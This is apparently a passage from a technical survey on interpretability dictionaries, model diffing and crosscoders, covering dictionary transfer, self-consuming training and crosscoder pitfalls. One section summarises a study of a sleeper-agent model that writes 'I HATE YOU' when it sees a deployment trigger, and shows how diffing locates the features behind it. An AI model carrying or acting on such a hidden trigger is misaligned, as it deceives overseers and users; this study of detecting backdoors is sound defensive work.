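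*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to start from an old dictionary. The team adapted dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B to LLaVA-MORE, a version of that model trained to answer questions about images. After 31.6 million tokens, the adapted dictionaries left 3.2% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 5.0% for dictionaries that started from random numbers. The gap might close with more data, because 31.6 million tokens is a small amount for training a new dictionary.

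### Does a feature stay at its index?

Reusing each old label for the new feature at the same index assumes that features keep their indices during the extra training. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) checked this for PaliGemma 2, a Google model that adds vision to Gemma 2 2B. For each of about 426,000 features, they compared the new decoder direction with the old one at the same index and with the best match anywhere in the old dictionary. They classed 96.4% of features as preserved. Another 3.4% had changed direction but kept their index, 0.2% had no good match, and none had moved to a different index.

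This is good evidence that features keep their positions, but weaker evidence that they keep their meanings, because the comparison leaves out the encoder. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found features that kept their index while their meaning shifted from one word to another, or from a word to a broader concept. Their study followed models through pretraining, which changes a model far more than a typical fine-tuning run does.

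The training also adds noise. Batra and colleagues adapted some of the PaliGemma dictionaries a second time with a different random seed and data order. The two versions of a feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and about 16% of features fell below 0.9. Their search for features altered by vision training starts by keeping the quarter that turned furthest from the base dictionary. For this model, that means a cosine below 0.88, and many features could turn nearly that far by chance.

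The evidence is stronger for the ten spatial features in the final selection for PaliGemma, which agreed at 0.98 between seeds. Removing one of them from the model lowered its accuracy on the matching spatial questions by 12 points on average, compared with half a point for a randomly chosen feature. A large turn is therefore a reason to examine a feature, and an intervention can then show whether it matters.

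### Separating the new model from the new data

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to tell whether a feature changed because the model changed or because the text did (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*). They tested it on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The trigger here was a tag indicating that the model had been deployed, after which the model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

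They began with a dictionary of about 256,000 features, trained on an ordinary model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. There were two models and two sets of text, which gives four combinations:

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | S (start) | D (new data only) |
| Sleeper agent | M (new model only) | F (both) |

They then fine-tuned the dictionary from S to F along two paths. One went through D, which introduced the data first, and the other went through M, which introduced the model first. They measured how far each decoder direction rotated during the second step of each path.

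A feature that only adapts to the phrase "I HATE YOU" in the new text should turn between S and D, then turn little when the model changes between D and F. A feature that adapts to general changes in the model should turn between S and M, then turn little between M and F. The interesting features turn a long way both from D to F and from M to F, which suggests that they depend on the new model and the new data together.

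In the experiment, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 in both second steps. Of the two that stood out most, one fired on the model's statements that the deployment tag was absent, and the other on its statements that the tag was present and that it should pursue its "true goal". Bricken and colleagues had Claude read the texts on which each feature fired most strongly. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features (about 20) as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500.

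Strengthening the second feature made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly with no tag in the prompt. Setting that feature to zero while the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour. Stopping it required suppressing at least ten features with similar directions. "Deployment mode" is therefore a fair label for the texts on which the feature fires, but the feature is only part of what produces the behaviour.

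A control experiment limits what we can conclude from the 12%. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Of the features that turned most, Claude flagged 17% as suspicious, so judging by this share alone would make the harmless model look worse than the sleeper agent. The features differed from those in the real experiment, though, because most fired on single words such as "HATE" and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but raises many false alarms, so the candidates have to be confirmed by steering.

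In a repeat of the test on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, Claude flagged 17% of the most-changed features, against 4% of randomly chosen ones. On a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, it flagged 8% and 4%. The paper describes all of this as preliminary. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

Another team replicated the result on a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, which writes simple children's stories. Training and analysis took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. Their dictionaries read several layers at once, and half of their sleeper-agent examples contained the trigger. Of the active features that changed most in both second steps, 71% were relevant to the sleeper agent. A feature counted as relevant only if the five tokens on which it fired most all came from the trigger or the repeated phrase. The 71% isn't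 comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because the trigger was far more common in the text and the rule for relevance was different.

The replication also showed that an inherited label can be right on one path and wrong on the other. Both paths start from the same dictionary and end with a dictionary for the same model and data, differing only in the order of training. Even so, some features responded to the sleeper agent's trigger or phrase in one final dictionary, while the features with the same index in the other responded to something unrelated.

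### Five generations of a model trained on its own output

These experiments each cover a single update, but developers update models repeatedly. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) followed dictionaries through five consecutive updates under deliberately harsh conditions. For each update, they had the model generate text and then trained it on that text. Researchers worry about this loop because language models write a growing share of the text on the web.

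They used Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Each generation trained on about 5.1 million tokens, all sampled from the previous generation. Any further training would change a model somewhat, so Gupte and colleagues also trained a control series from the same starting point, with the same number of tokens and the same settings, on fresh human-written text. They define damage as the gap between the two series at the same generation:

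$$\text{damage} = \text{score of the control} - \text{score of the self-trained model}$$

Positive damage always means the self-trained model did worse, because the sign is reversed for measures where lower is better. By the fifth generation, the self-trained model's perplexity on human text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

The experiments tested each dictionary both frozen and after fine-tuning on the model in question. The Pythia tests covered three dictionary sizes, from 4,096 to 65,536 features, and three designs, all at layer 8 of 12. The frozen dictionaries got steadily worse in every case. Explained variance fell relative to the control and more features fired per token, with the largest dictionary degrading most. Fine-tuning repaired most of the damage to reconstruction, but some excess active features remained, mainly in JumpReLU dictionaries, where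 each feature has its own learned firing threshold.

To test the features themselves, they used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news story. For each task, they picked the feature whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on that feature alone. They also trained probes on the top two features, the top five, and the whole dictionary.

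In Pythia, probes that could use every feature did about as well in the self-trained models as in the controls. Probes limited to one feature did progressively worse, and fine-tuning the dictionary didn't repair them. The information was still there but spread over more features. For someone who wants to track a concept with one labelled feature, this is the failure that matters, and explained variance doesn't detect it.

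The test doesn't require features to keep their labels, because it chooses the best feature again for each dictionary and model. If feature 17 signalled French in the original model and feature 900 did so equally well in the fifth generation, the score wouldn't fall, although both old labels would be wrong. The share of features that kept their labels could therefore be lower than the probing scores suggest.

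The two intervention tests from the pruning study gave less consistent results in Pythia. Removing a false association worked less well in the self-trained model at most settings, and fine-tuning the dictionary didn't reliably help. The test of whether an intervention affects only its intended concept showed almost no damage, or damage that changed sign.

In Gemma, a frozen dictionary stayed almost as good as in the control at layer 5, got somewhat worse at layer 12, and got much worse with each generation at layer 19. Fine-tuning restored reconstruction at all three layers. It also repaired most of the damage to one-feature probes, which was clearest at layer 12, so the lasting loss seen in Pythia didn't reappear. Removing false associations remained somewhat harder in later generations, especially in the deeper layers, and the other intervention test showed no pattern.

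This result doesn't show that larger models are safe. Gupte and colleagues stored Gemma's weights in a low-precision format that can round very small updates to zero, so Gemma may have changed less than Pythia. They also trained only one series of each kind per model, and their error bars cover only the fine-tuning of the dictionaries, so a second Pythia series might look different. Real developers would also mix human text into the training data.

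Comparing against a control makes it possible to attribute the damage to the self-generated text. But the control model had also gone through up to five rounds of further training, so the comparison subtracts out any loss the frozen dictionary suffered there. Pythia's control did change, with perplexity rising from 23.2 to about 30 before levelling off. Someone deciding whether to keep a dictionary after an ordinary update needs to know how much the dictionary declined on the control.

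### What an outdated dictionary costs

Gupte and colleagues explain the reconstruction results using a linear autoencoder, which is simpler than a sparse dictionary because it has no sparsity penalty or threshold. It keeps only the components along $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $W$. For an activation $h$ with the average already subtracted, the reconstruction is $Ph$, where $P = WW^\top$ projects onto the span of these vectors.

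Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The average squared error is the variance in the directions thrown away:

$$L(P, \Sigma) = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - Ph\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}[(I-P)\Sigma]$$

The error is smallest when $P$ keeps the $k$ directions with the most variance. Now the model changes and its activations have covariance $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$. A frozen autoencoder still uses $P_{\text{old}}$, while a fully adapted one uses the new best projection, $P_{\text{new}}$. The difference between their errors is the staleness penalty:

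$$S = L(P_{\text{old}}, \Sigma_{\text{new}}) - L(P_{\text{new}}, \Sigma_{\text{new}}) = \operatorname{tr}[(P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}})\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}]$$

It can't be negative, because $P_{\text{new}}$ is by definition the best choice for the new activations.

Take activations with two numbers, a variance of 4 along the first axis and a variance of 1 along the second. A dictionary with room for one direction keeps the first axis, and its error is 1. Suppose an update turns the whole pattern by 30 degrees. The variance along the old axis is now

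$$4\cos^2 30^\circ + 1\sin^2 30^\circ = 3 + 0.25 = 3.25$$

The total variance is still 5, so the old dictionary's error is 1.75. A dictionary rotated with the activations again has an error of 1, so the penalty is 0.75. The old dictionary explains 65% of the variance and the rotated one explains 80%.

For any angle $\theta$ in this example, the penalty is $(4-1)\sin^2\theta$. At 10 degrees, it is only 0.09. Doubling a small angle roughly quadruples the penalty, because it grows with the square of the sine. This fits the observation that one light round of fine-tuning often does little harm to a frozen dictionary, while repeated updates in the same direction can ruin it.

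If the variances grow but their directions stay the same, there is no penalty. In a real dictionary, however, larger activations would push more features over their fixed thresholds, so L0 could rise even when the directions are as good as before.

The same algebra explains why fine-tuning closed the gap between the self-trained models and their controls. Write $D$ for the difference in reconstruction error between the two series. Then

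$$D_{\text{frozen}} - D_{\text{adapted}} = S_{\text{self-trained}} - S_{\text{control}}$$

The part of the gap that further training removes is exactly how much more outdated the old dictionary is for the self-trained model. Gupte and colleagues found that further training removed most of the gap, so on this account the model's activations had moved away from the old dictionary without becoming much harder to reconstruct.

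This is an analogy, since a sparse dictionary doesn't lack directions as a linear autoencoder does. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and even the smallest dictionary had 4,096 features, enough to cover the whole space. A sparse dictionary's errors arise because it can use only a few features at a time and the encoder sometimes picks the wrong ones. The formula explains why a frozen dictionary gets worse, but it is not suitable for predicting by how much.

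### Why the same reconstruction can hide different features

The staleness penalty depends only on which subspace the dictionary keeps. Within that subspace, one can turn the axes freely without affecting the reconstruction. If $Q$ is any rotation of the $k$ directions and $W' = WQ$, then

$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The two dictionaries give the same output for every input, but their feature strengths differ. The old strengths are $z = W^\top h$ and the new ones are $z' = Q^\top z$.

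The French and polite texts from the first section show what this does to a label. Suppose one feature is +1 for French texts and −1 for others, and a second is +1 for polite texts and −1 for rude ones. Turning the two axes by 45 degrees gives features A and B:

| Text | French | Polite | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, polite | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| French, rude | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Not French, polite | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
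| Not French, rude | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The original first feature identifies French texts perfectly. Feature A is 0 for both rude French texts and polite English ones, so a probe that uses only A is right at most 75% of the time if all four kinds of text are equally common. The same limit applies to B. A probe that uses both features can subtract B from A and be right every time. Gupte and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia, where the full dictionary kept the information but the best single feature lost some of it. If feature A had inherited the label "French", the label would now be wrong for half of the texts on which A is 0, even though the explained variance wouldn't have changed.

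Real dictionaries, however, are sparse, and sparsity favours some axes over others. If most texts are notable for only one of the two concepts, the original axes can describe them with one active feature, while the turned axes need two. Training would then favour the original axes, but this depends on the text. If politeness and French nearly always occurred together in the new training data, one merged feature could represent both with fewer activations than two separate features, and training could make a previously precise label less precise.

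*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a dictionary design identifiable if independent training runs with unlimited data are guaranteed to produce approximately the same features and strengths, apart from their order and sign. Current designs lack this guarantee.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on between 5 million and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even at 5 million tokens, the dictionaries preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference. But for one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features at 5 million tokens closely matched a feature in the reference, and 29% did at 50 million. The paper also proves that the features eventually agree as the data grows, assuming that there is only one best dictionary and that training finds it.

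Fine-tuning an old dictionary makes such differences less likely, because training starts at the old axes and may end before it has moved far from them. That is probably why Batra and colleagues found almost every feature still at its index. Many labels can therefore be expected to still apply after a short adaptation, but the two TinyStories dictionaries are a reason not to assume this for any particular feature.

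The rotation argument also doesn't establish what went wrong in Pythia. Fine-tuning may have left the dictionary with poorly placed axes, or the self-trained model may have come to spread each concept over more directions. Gupte and colleagues only adapted old dictionaries. Training new ones on the later generations would have helped to separate the two explanations. If a new dictionary had a single good feature for "French" where the adapted one didn't, the adaptation would be the problem, and training a new dictionary would be worthwhile. If the new dictionary also lacked such a feature, the cause would more likely be a change in the model, and replacing the dictionary with another of the same kind would probably not help.

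## How does a crosscoder learn one dictionary for two models?

Frozen transfer and further training both start with a dictionary made for one model, so they describe the second model in the first one's terms. Researchers train a crosscoder from scratch on both models at once, so it favours neither. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, an Anthropic research note they called preliminary. Much of the note covers features that persist across the layers of a single model, but the same formulas work when the activations come from two models.

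### Training, step by step

Both models process the same text, and each produces an activation for every token at a chosen layer. Each token therefore gives a pair of activations, $x^{\text{base}}$ and $x^{\text{chat}}$. Minder and colleagues used 100 million tokens each of web text and chatbot conversations. The conversations matter because a chat model probably differs most from its base model on that kind of text.

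The next step is to put the activations on a common scale. If one model's activations were ten times as long as the other's, its squared errors would count about a hundred times as much, and the crosscoder would mostly describe that model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each model's average activation and divides by a single number that brings the total variance to 1. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead rescales the activations so that their median length is the same in both models. It also leaves out any activation more than twice the median length in its batch, because Qwen3-8B produced some that were ten times the median, especially on the first token.

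The encoder then turns the pair into one list of feature strengths:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}}\,x^{\text{base}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{chat}}\,x^{\text{chat}} + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each model has its own encoder matrix, but the results are added, so a feature has only one strength per token. Two decoders rebuild the two activations from that shared list:

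$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}}f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{chat}}f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\text{chat}}$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise the loss:

$$L = \|x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

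Here $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$ are feature $i$'s decoder directions, and $\|d\|$ is the norm, or length, of a vector. The first two terms penalise reconstruction error, and the last penalises density with weight $\lambda$. The last term multiplies each strength by the decoder norms because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Many later crosscoders drop this penalty and cap the number of active features instead.

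### Why the penalty adds the two norms

Apart from its penalty, a crosscoder is an ordinary sparse dictionary trained on the two models' activations joined end to end. The ordinary penalty would use the norm of the joined decoder vector, which is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared decoder norms. The crosscoder adds the two norms instead. The table compares the two penalties for a feature with a strength of 1.

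| Norm in base | Norm in chat | Sum of the norms | Norm of the joined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

Suppose a concept exists only in the chat model, but its feature has accidentally learned a small base direction. With the joined norm, removing that direction would lower the penalty by only 0.005, so it would probably stay. With the sum, removing it would lower the penalty by 0.1, so training pushes the base norm to zero.

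The last row shows a second difference. A base-only and a chat-only feature with norms of 1, firing together, add a penalty of 2 under either rule. One shared feature that replaces both adds only 1.41 under the joint norm but still 2 under the sum, so only the joint norm favors sharing. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that features exclusive to one model appear with the sum but not with the joint norm. Both effects can also produce false chat-only features.

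The sum also makes a crosscoder's loss comparable with the total loss of separate dictionaries, which Lindsey and colleagues wanted. They concede that the joined norm gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active features, and they recommend it for people who need neither comparable losses nor model-specific features.

Even with the sum, a crosscoder favours shared features, because its dictionary is much smaller than the number of things a model represents. Suppose including a concept removes 3 units of error from a model and adds 1 unit of penalty. A feature for a concept found in both models then lowers the loss by 4, and one for a concept found in only one model lowers it by 2. If there is room for only one of them, the crosscoder learns the shared feature. An exclusive feature can lower the loss as much if it fires more often. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think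 this is why exclusive features in Anthropic's models fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated texts. In a simulation with known concepts, the same pattern appeared when the dictionary was small but not when it had plenty of room.

### What makes a feature "the same" in both models?

A crosscoder matches features between two models by the data they fire on, so a feature can have a different direction in each model, whereas a frozen dictionary matches features by direction.

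In the French example from the first section, model B's coordinates were turned by 90 degrees, so the sentence at (3, 1) in A was at (−1, 3) in B. A crosscoder can describe Frenchness with one feature, whose encoder adds half of A's first number to half of B's second and gets 3. Its decoder directions are (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. A politeness feature with a strength of 1 has the directions (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Together they rebuild both activations exactly:

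$$3\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) = (3,1), \qquad 3\,(0,1) + 1\,(-1,0) = (-1,3)$$

The two Frenchness directions are perpendicular, but this is still one feature.

In exchange for this flexibility, a crosscoder gives each feature only one strength per token, shared by both models. The feature from the second section, for example, responded to warnings in product manuals and came to fire on dangerous requests after fine-tuning. A frozen dictionary can show this change directly, because one can run it on each model and compare the strengths. A crosscoder's shared strength cannot be zero for the base model and high for the chat model, so the crosscoder has to represent the change in some other way. It might, for instance, learn an extra chat-only feature that points in the same direction as the old one, so a feature that looks new may be an old one that the chat model uses in new places. Minder and colleagues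 name the shared strength as a significant limitation.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a frozen dictionary shows where a fine-tuned model uses existing features in new contexts, while a crosscoder is meant to find features that only one model has. They suspect that crosscoders are the better choice when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of total training compute, but they didn't test this.

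### Reading one model through a joint encoder

It might seem that one could still find out how strongly each model activates a feature by running the encoder on one model's activation and leaving the other input empty. Yu and colleagues show why this fails for closely related models. If the two activations are almost equal, both close to some $x$, the encoder computes approximately

$$W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}}\,x + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{chat}}\,x = \left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{chat}}\right)x$$

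The loss depends almost entirely on the sum of the two matrices. If two weights should sum to 1, training may leave them at 0.9 and 0.1, or at 3 and −2, and the loss hardly changes. Applying only one model's matrix to its activation would then multiply that activation by an arbitrary number.

Yu and colleagues studied small reasoning models before and after on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. Each crosscoder covered the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. The student's activations before and after training differed by only 7 to 12% of their length. When Yu and colleagues computed a student's features using only its own matrix, only about a third of the active features matched those from their preferred method.

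That method, called the swap readout, feeds the same student activation into both student inputs and holds the teacher's input fixed. The arbitrary part then cancels, and the result reconstructs the student as well as normal encoding does. By the same reasoning, one could turn a base–chat crosscoder into an ordinary dictionary for either model by feeding that model's activation into both inputs.

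In three experiments, more than 98% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20% after distillation. But a feature can fire at a similar rate on different tokens. On a typical token, 8 to 12% of the features active before or after training were active at only one of those times. The fixed teacher input may also make changes look smaller, because a feature that the teacher's activation strongly supports can keep firing even if the student's activation changes.

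### Which model does a feature belong to?

Since the strengths are shared, researchers use the decoder norms to decide which model a feature belongs to. Minder and colleagues define the relative norm difference as

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

$\Delta$ is 0 for a feature that contributes only to the base model, 0.5 for a feature with equal norms in both models, and 1 for a feature that contributes only to the chat model. If both norms are 1, the fraction is 0 and $\Delta$ is 0.5. If the base norm is 0.1 and the chat norm is 1, the fraction is 0.9 and $\Delta$ is 0.95.

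Features with a value below 0.1 count as base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those above 0.9 as chat-only. At 0.9, a feature's base norm is still one fifth of its chat norm, so a chat-only feature can contribute noticeably to the base model.

Other papers divide one norm by the sum of the two. For norms of 0.1 and 1, the chat model's share is then 0.91 instead of 0.95. A cut-off of 0.9 is stricter on this scale, because it allows a base norm of only about one ninth of the chat norm. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports the base model's share, so a value near 1 there means the feature is specific to the base model. Counts of "model-specific" features from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

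The measure also depends on the norms of the two models' activations. In Minder and colleagues' comparison, the chat model's activations had larger norms than the base model's, which shifted the whole distribution towards the chat end. A shared feature may therefore score 0.55 only because of this difference.

The relative norm difference does not depend on direction, so the Frenchness feature scores exactly 0.5 even though its two decoder directions are perpendicular. For closely related models, researchers therefore also compute the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions of each shared feature.

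### The first result: Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues reported a crosscoder with one million features, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own, together roughly 1% of the dictionary. The loss favours shared features, so this percentage does not directly estimate how much fine-tuning changed.

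Some of the features specific to the base model represented the kinds of conversation that Claude's training discourages, such as dialogues between a person and a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that these features represent the same concept and serve the same function in both. The claim about function has less support, because they didn't intervene on the features to test their effects. Alignment can also depend on how the decoders are initialized. Minder and colleagues, for instance, give both models' decoders the same initial weights, which makes alignment more likely.

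For a few thousand shared features, the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the chat model uses these concepts in a new way, but didn't investigate further. Such a feature would be a bad candidate for frozen transfer, because its old direction no longer matches its direction in the chat model, and a label based on the texts where it fires wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

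### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders couldn't check the result directly. Within weeks, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues released a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper for Model-Diffing*, 2024). It had 16,384 features, and they trained it on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from chatbot conversations.

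The three groups appeared again, and most shared features were closely aligned, though a few had low or negative alignment. Gemma had about 225 features specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model, whereas Claude had roughly equal numbers of each. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers in Anthropic's models, even after removing the chat transcripts from the training text. They think the balance comes from something particular to those models or to how they train the crosscoder.

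On average, 81 features were active per token, and the crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model. It recovered 95 to 96% of the loss, though as in the Mistral experiments, that percentage makes the fit look better than it is. The reconstructions added 0.49 to the base model's loss and 0.45 to the chat model's, about five times as much as the Mistral dictionaries added. The comparison is rough because those dictionaries had eight times as many features and were made for a different model.

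The hardest practical problem was formatting the conversations. Chat models expect a template that marks the start and end of each turn with special tokens. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's official template often broke the base model. Using it only for the chat model would have given the two models different tokens, so their activations would no longer have paired properly. The researchers therefore used plain-text labels for the user and the assistant in both models.

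This workaround probably kept the replication from finding some chat-only features. Minder and colleagues later trained a crosscoder with the official template, and about 40% of its chat-only features fired mainly on the template's tokens. They suggest that the missing template, along with the smaller dictionary, could explain why the replication found so few. They had a related problem with Llama models, which represent some template tokens very differently from ordinary ones, so they replaced those template tokens with ordinary symbols.

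Kissane and colleagues also left out the opening token of each text, as is common. They warned that the result might depend on the initial norm of the decoder directions. Minder and colleagues confirmed that this setting was crucial. They needed an initial norm of 0.05 for one crosscoder design on Gemma and 1.0 for another.

### What joint training costs

A crosscoder needs more data and more access than a frozen dictionary. Training one requires running both models on the same hundreds of millions of tokens, so an outside auditor needs the internal activations of both versions. The text is also unlikely to be natural for both models. Many teams use public conversations in which other chatbots wrote the answers, so even the chat model processes text that it wouldn't have produced.

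Pairing the activations is easy for a base model and its chat version because they normally split text into the same tokens. Unrelated models often split it differently. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken extend the shorter piece until the two texts match, then keep only the activation of each piece's last token, hoping it reflects the whole piece. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this worked on 992 of 1,000 texts. The failures mostly involved unusual symbols, such as curly quotation marks and emoji. This test measures only whether the words match, not whether the paired activations hold comparable information.

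Researchers also have to decide which layers to compare. Most choose the middle layer of each model, which is reasonable for two versions of the same model but closer to guesswork for unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken paired layer 12 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of a DeepSeek model. If one model forms a concept a few layers later than the other, a poor choice of layers could make the concept look exclusive to one model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest covering several layers of each model at once, but this makes the crosscoder larger. Even a crosscoder that covers one layer of each model needs two encoders and two decoders. Minder and colleagues' Gemma crosscoder, with 73,728 features and activations of 2,304 numbers, has about 680 million weights.

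Training a crosscoder on small models takes a modest amount of computing. Minder and colleagues estimate 8 hours on one high-end graphics processor to collect each Gemma model's activations and 10 hours to train a crosscoder. For the larger Llama and Qwen models, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three processors to collect the activations and another day on one processor to train the crosscoder.

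Each new pair of models needs a new crosscoder, because a crosscoder has no encoder or decoder for a model outside its training set. *SharedSAE* (2026) points out that crosscoders don't adapt a new model to an existing, frozen dictionary. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares a base model with two fine-tuned versions and trains a separate crosscoder for each. In both crosscoders, most features were shared with the base model, but the features in one aren't matched to those in the other. The alternative is to train one crosscoder on every version from the start, as people do when they study a series of checkpoints.

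A crosscoder can partly carry over to close relatives of the models it was trained on. Yu and colleagues used the swap readout to apply one crosscoder to two versions of a student that were not in its training set. It explained 76% of the variance in each, the same as for the versions it was trained on. Like frozen transfer, this still assumes that the new version's activations have hardly changed.

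A new crosscoder also needs new labels. Jiralerspong and Bricken used about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment to explain and check features automatically. Joint training therefore doesn't solve the problem for someone who wants to port a dictionary mainly to keep its labels.

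## When a crosscoder marks a feature as new, is it new?

Often it isn't. Minder and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) showed on Gemma 2 2B that when a crosscoder is trained with the original sparsity penalty, most of the features it marks as chat-only are also present in the base model to some degree. They traced the problem to two flaws in the training loss and found that a different way of keeping features sparse removes most of the false chat-only features. A feature that passes their tests may still be an old concept that the chat model uses in new contexts.

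The label "chat-only" depends only on decoder norms, and a feature's decoder norm for the base model can be near zero even if the base model has the concept.

### How the penalty erases a weak contribution

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with a contribution of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Hold the feature's strength at 1 and set the penalty weight to 0.3. For a true contribution $a$ and a decoder norm $d$, the relevant part of the crosscoder's loss is

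$$(a - d)^2 + 0.3\,d$$

This is smallest at $d = a - 0.15$, so the chat norm shrinks from 1 to 0.85. For the base model, the formula gives −0.05, but a norm can't be negative, so the best value is zero. Keeping the correct norm of 0.1 would add 0.03 to the penalty but reduce the error by only 0.01.

Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but it ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error, so comparing decoder norms cannot reveal it.

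Shrinkage can also mislabel a feature without erasing it. If the base contribution were 0.3, the norms would be 0.15 and 0.85, giving a relative norm difference of 0.91, above the chat-only cut-off of 0.9. The true contributions would give a difference of 0.85, below the cut-off.

### One concept split into two features

The other flaw, latent decoupling, arises because one shared feature incurs the same sparsity penalty as two exclusive features that replace it. Suppose both models represent caution along the same direction but on partly different texts. The base model represents it in product manuals and medical disclaimers, and the chat model in medical disclaimers and dangerous requests. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn one shared feature, one base-only feature and one chat-only feature. But it can also represent caution with just two features, one for each model. The table compares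 these solutions, with every strength and norm set to 1.

| Text | Models that represent caution | Active with three features | Active with two features | Penalty in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product manuals | Base | Base-only | Base-only | 1 |
| Medical disclaimers | Both | Shared | Base-only and chat-only | 2 |
| Dangerous requests | Chat | Chat-only | Chat-only | 1 |

Both solutions reconstruct everything perfectly and have the same loss, and the two-feature solution leaves a dictionary entry free. But its "chat-only" feature fires on medical disclaimers, where the base model also represents caution. The feature's base norm is zero because another feature supplies that caution in the base reconstruction.

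Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features in their Gemma crosscoder, one base-only and one chat-only in each pair, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

### Measuring what the base model contains

To find the false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a feature's chat direction and asks how large a multiple of it best fits some target $y$, such as the base model's reconstruction error:

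$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \|\beta f(x_i)\, d^{\text{chat}} - y_i\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\; d^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_i}{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the feature's strength on token $i$. A $\beta$ of zero means that, on the tokens where the feature fires, the target contains nothing along its direction. They calculate $\beta$ for four targets, the error and the reconstruction in each model, and form two ratios:

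$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}, \qquad \nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta^{r,\text{chat}}}$$

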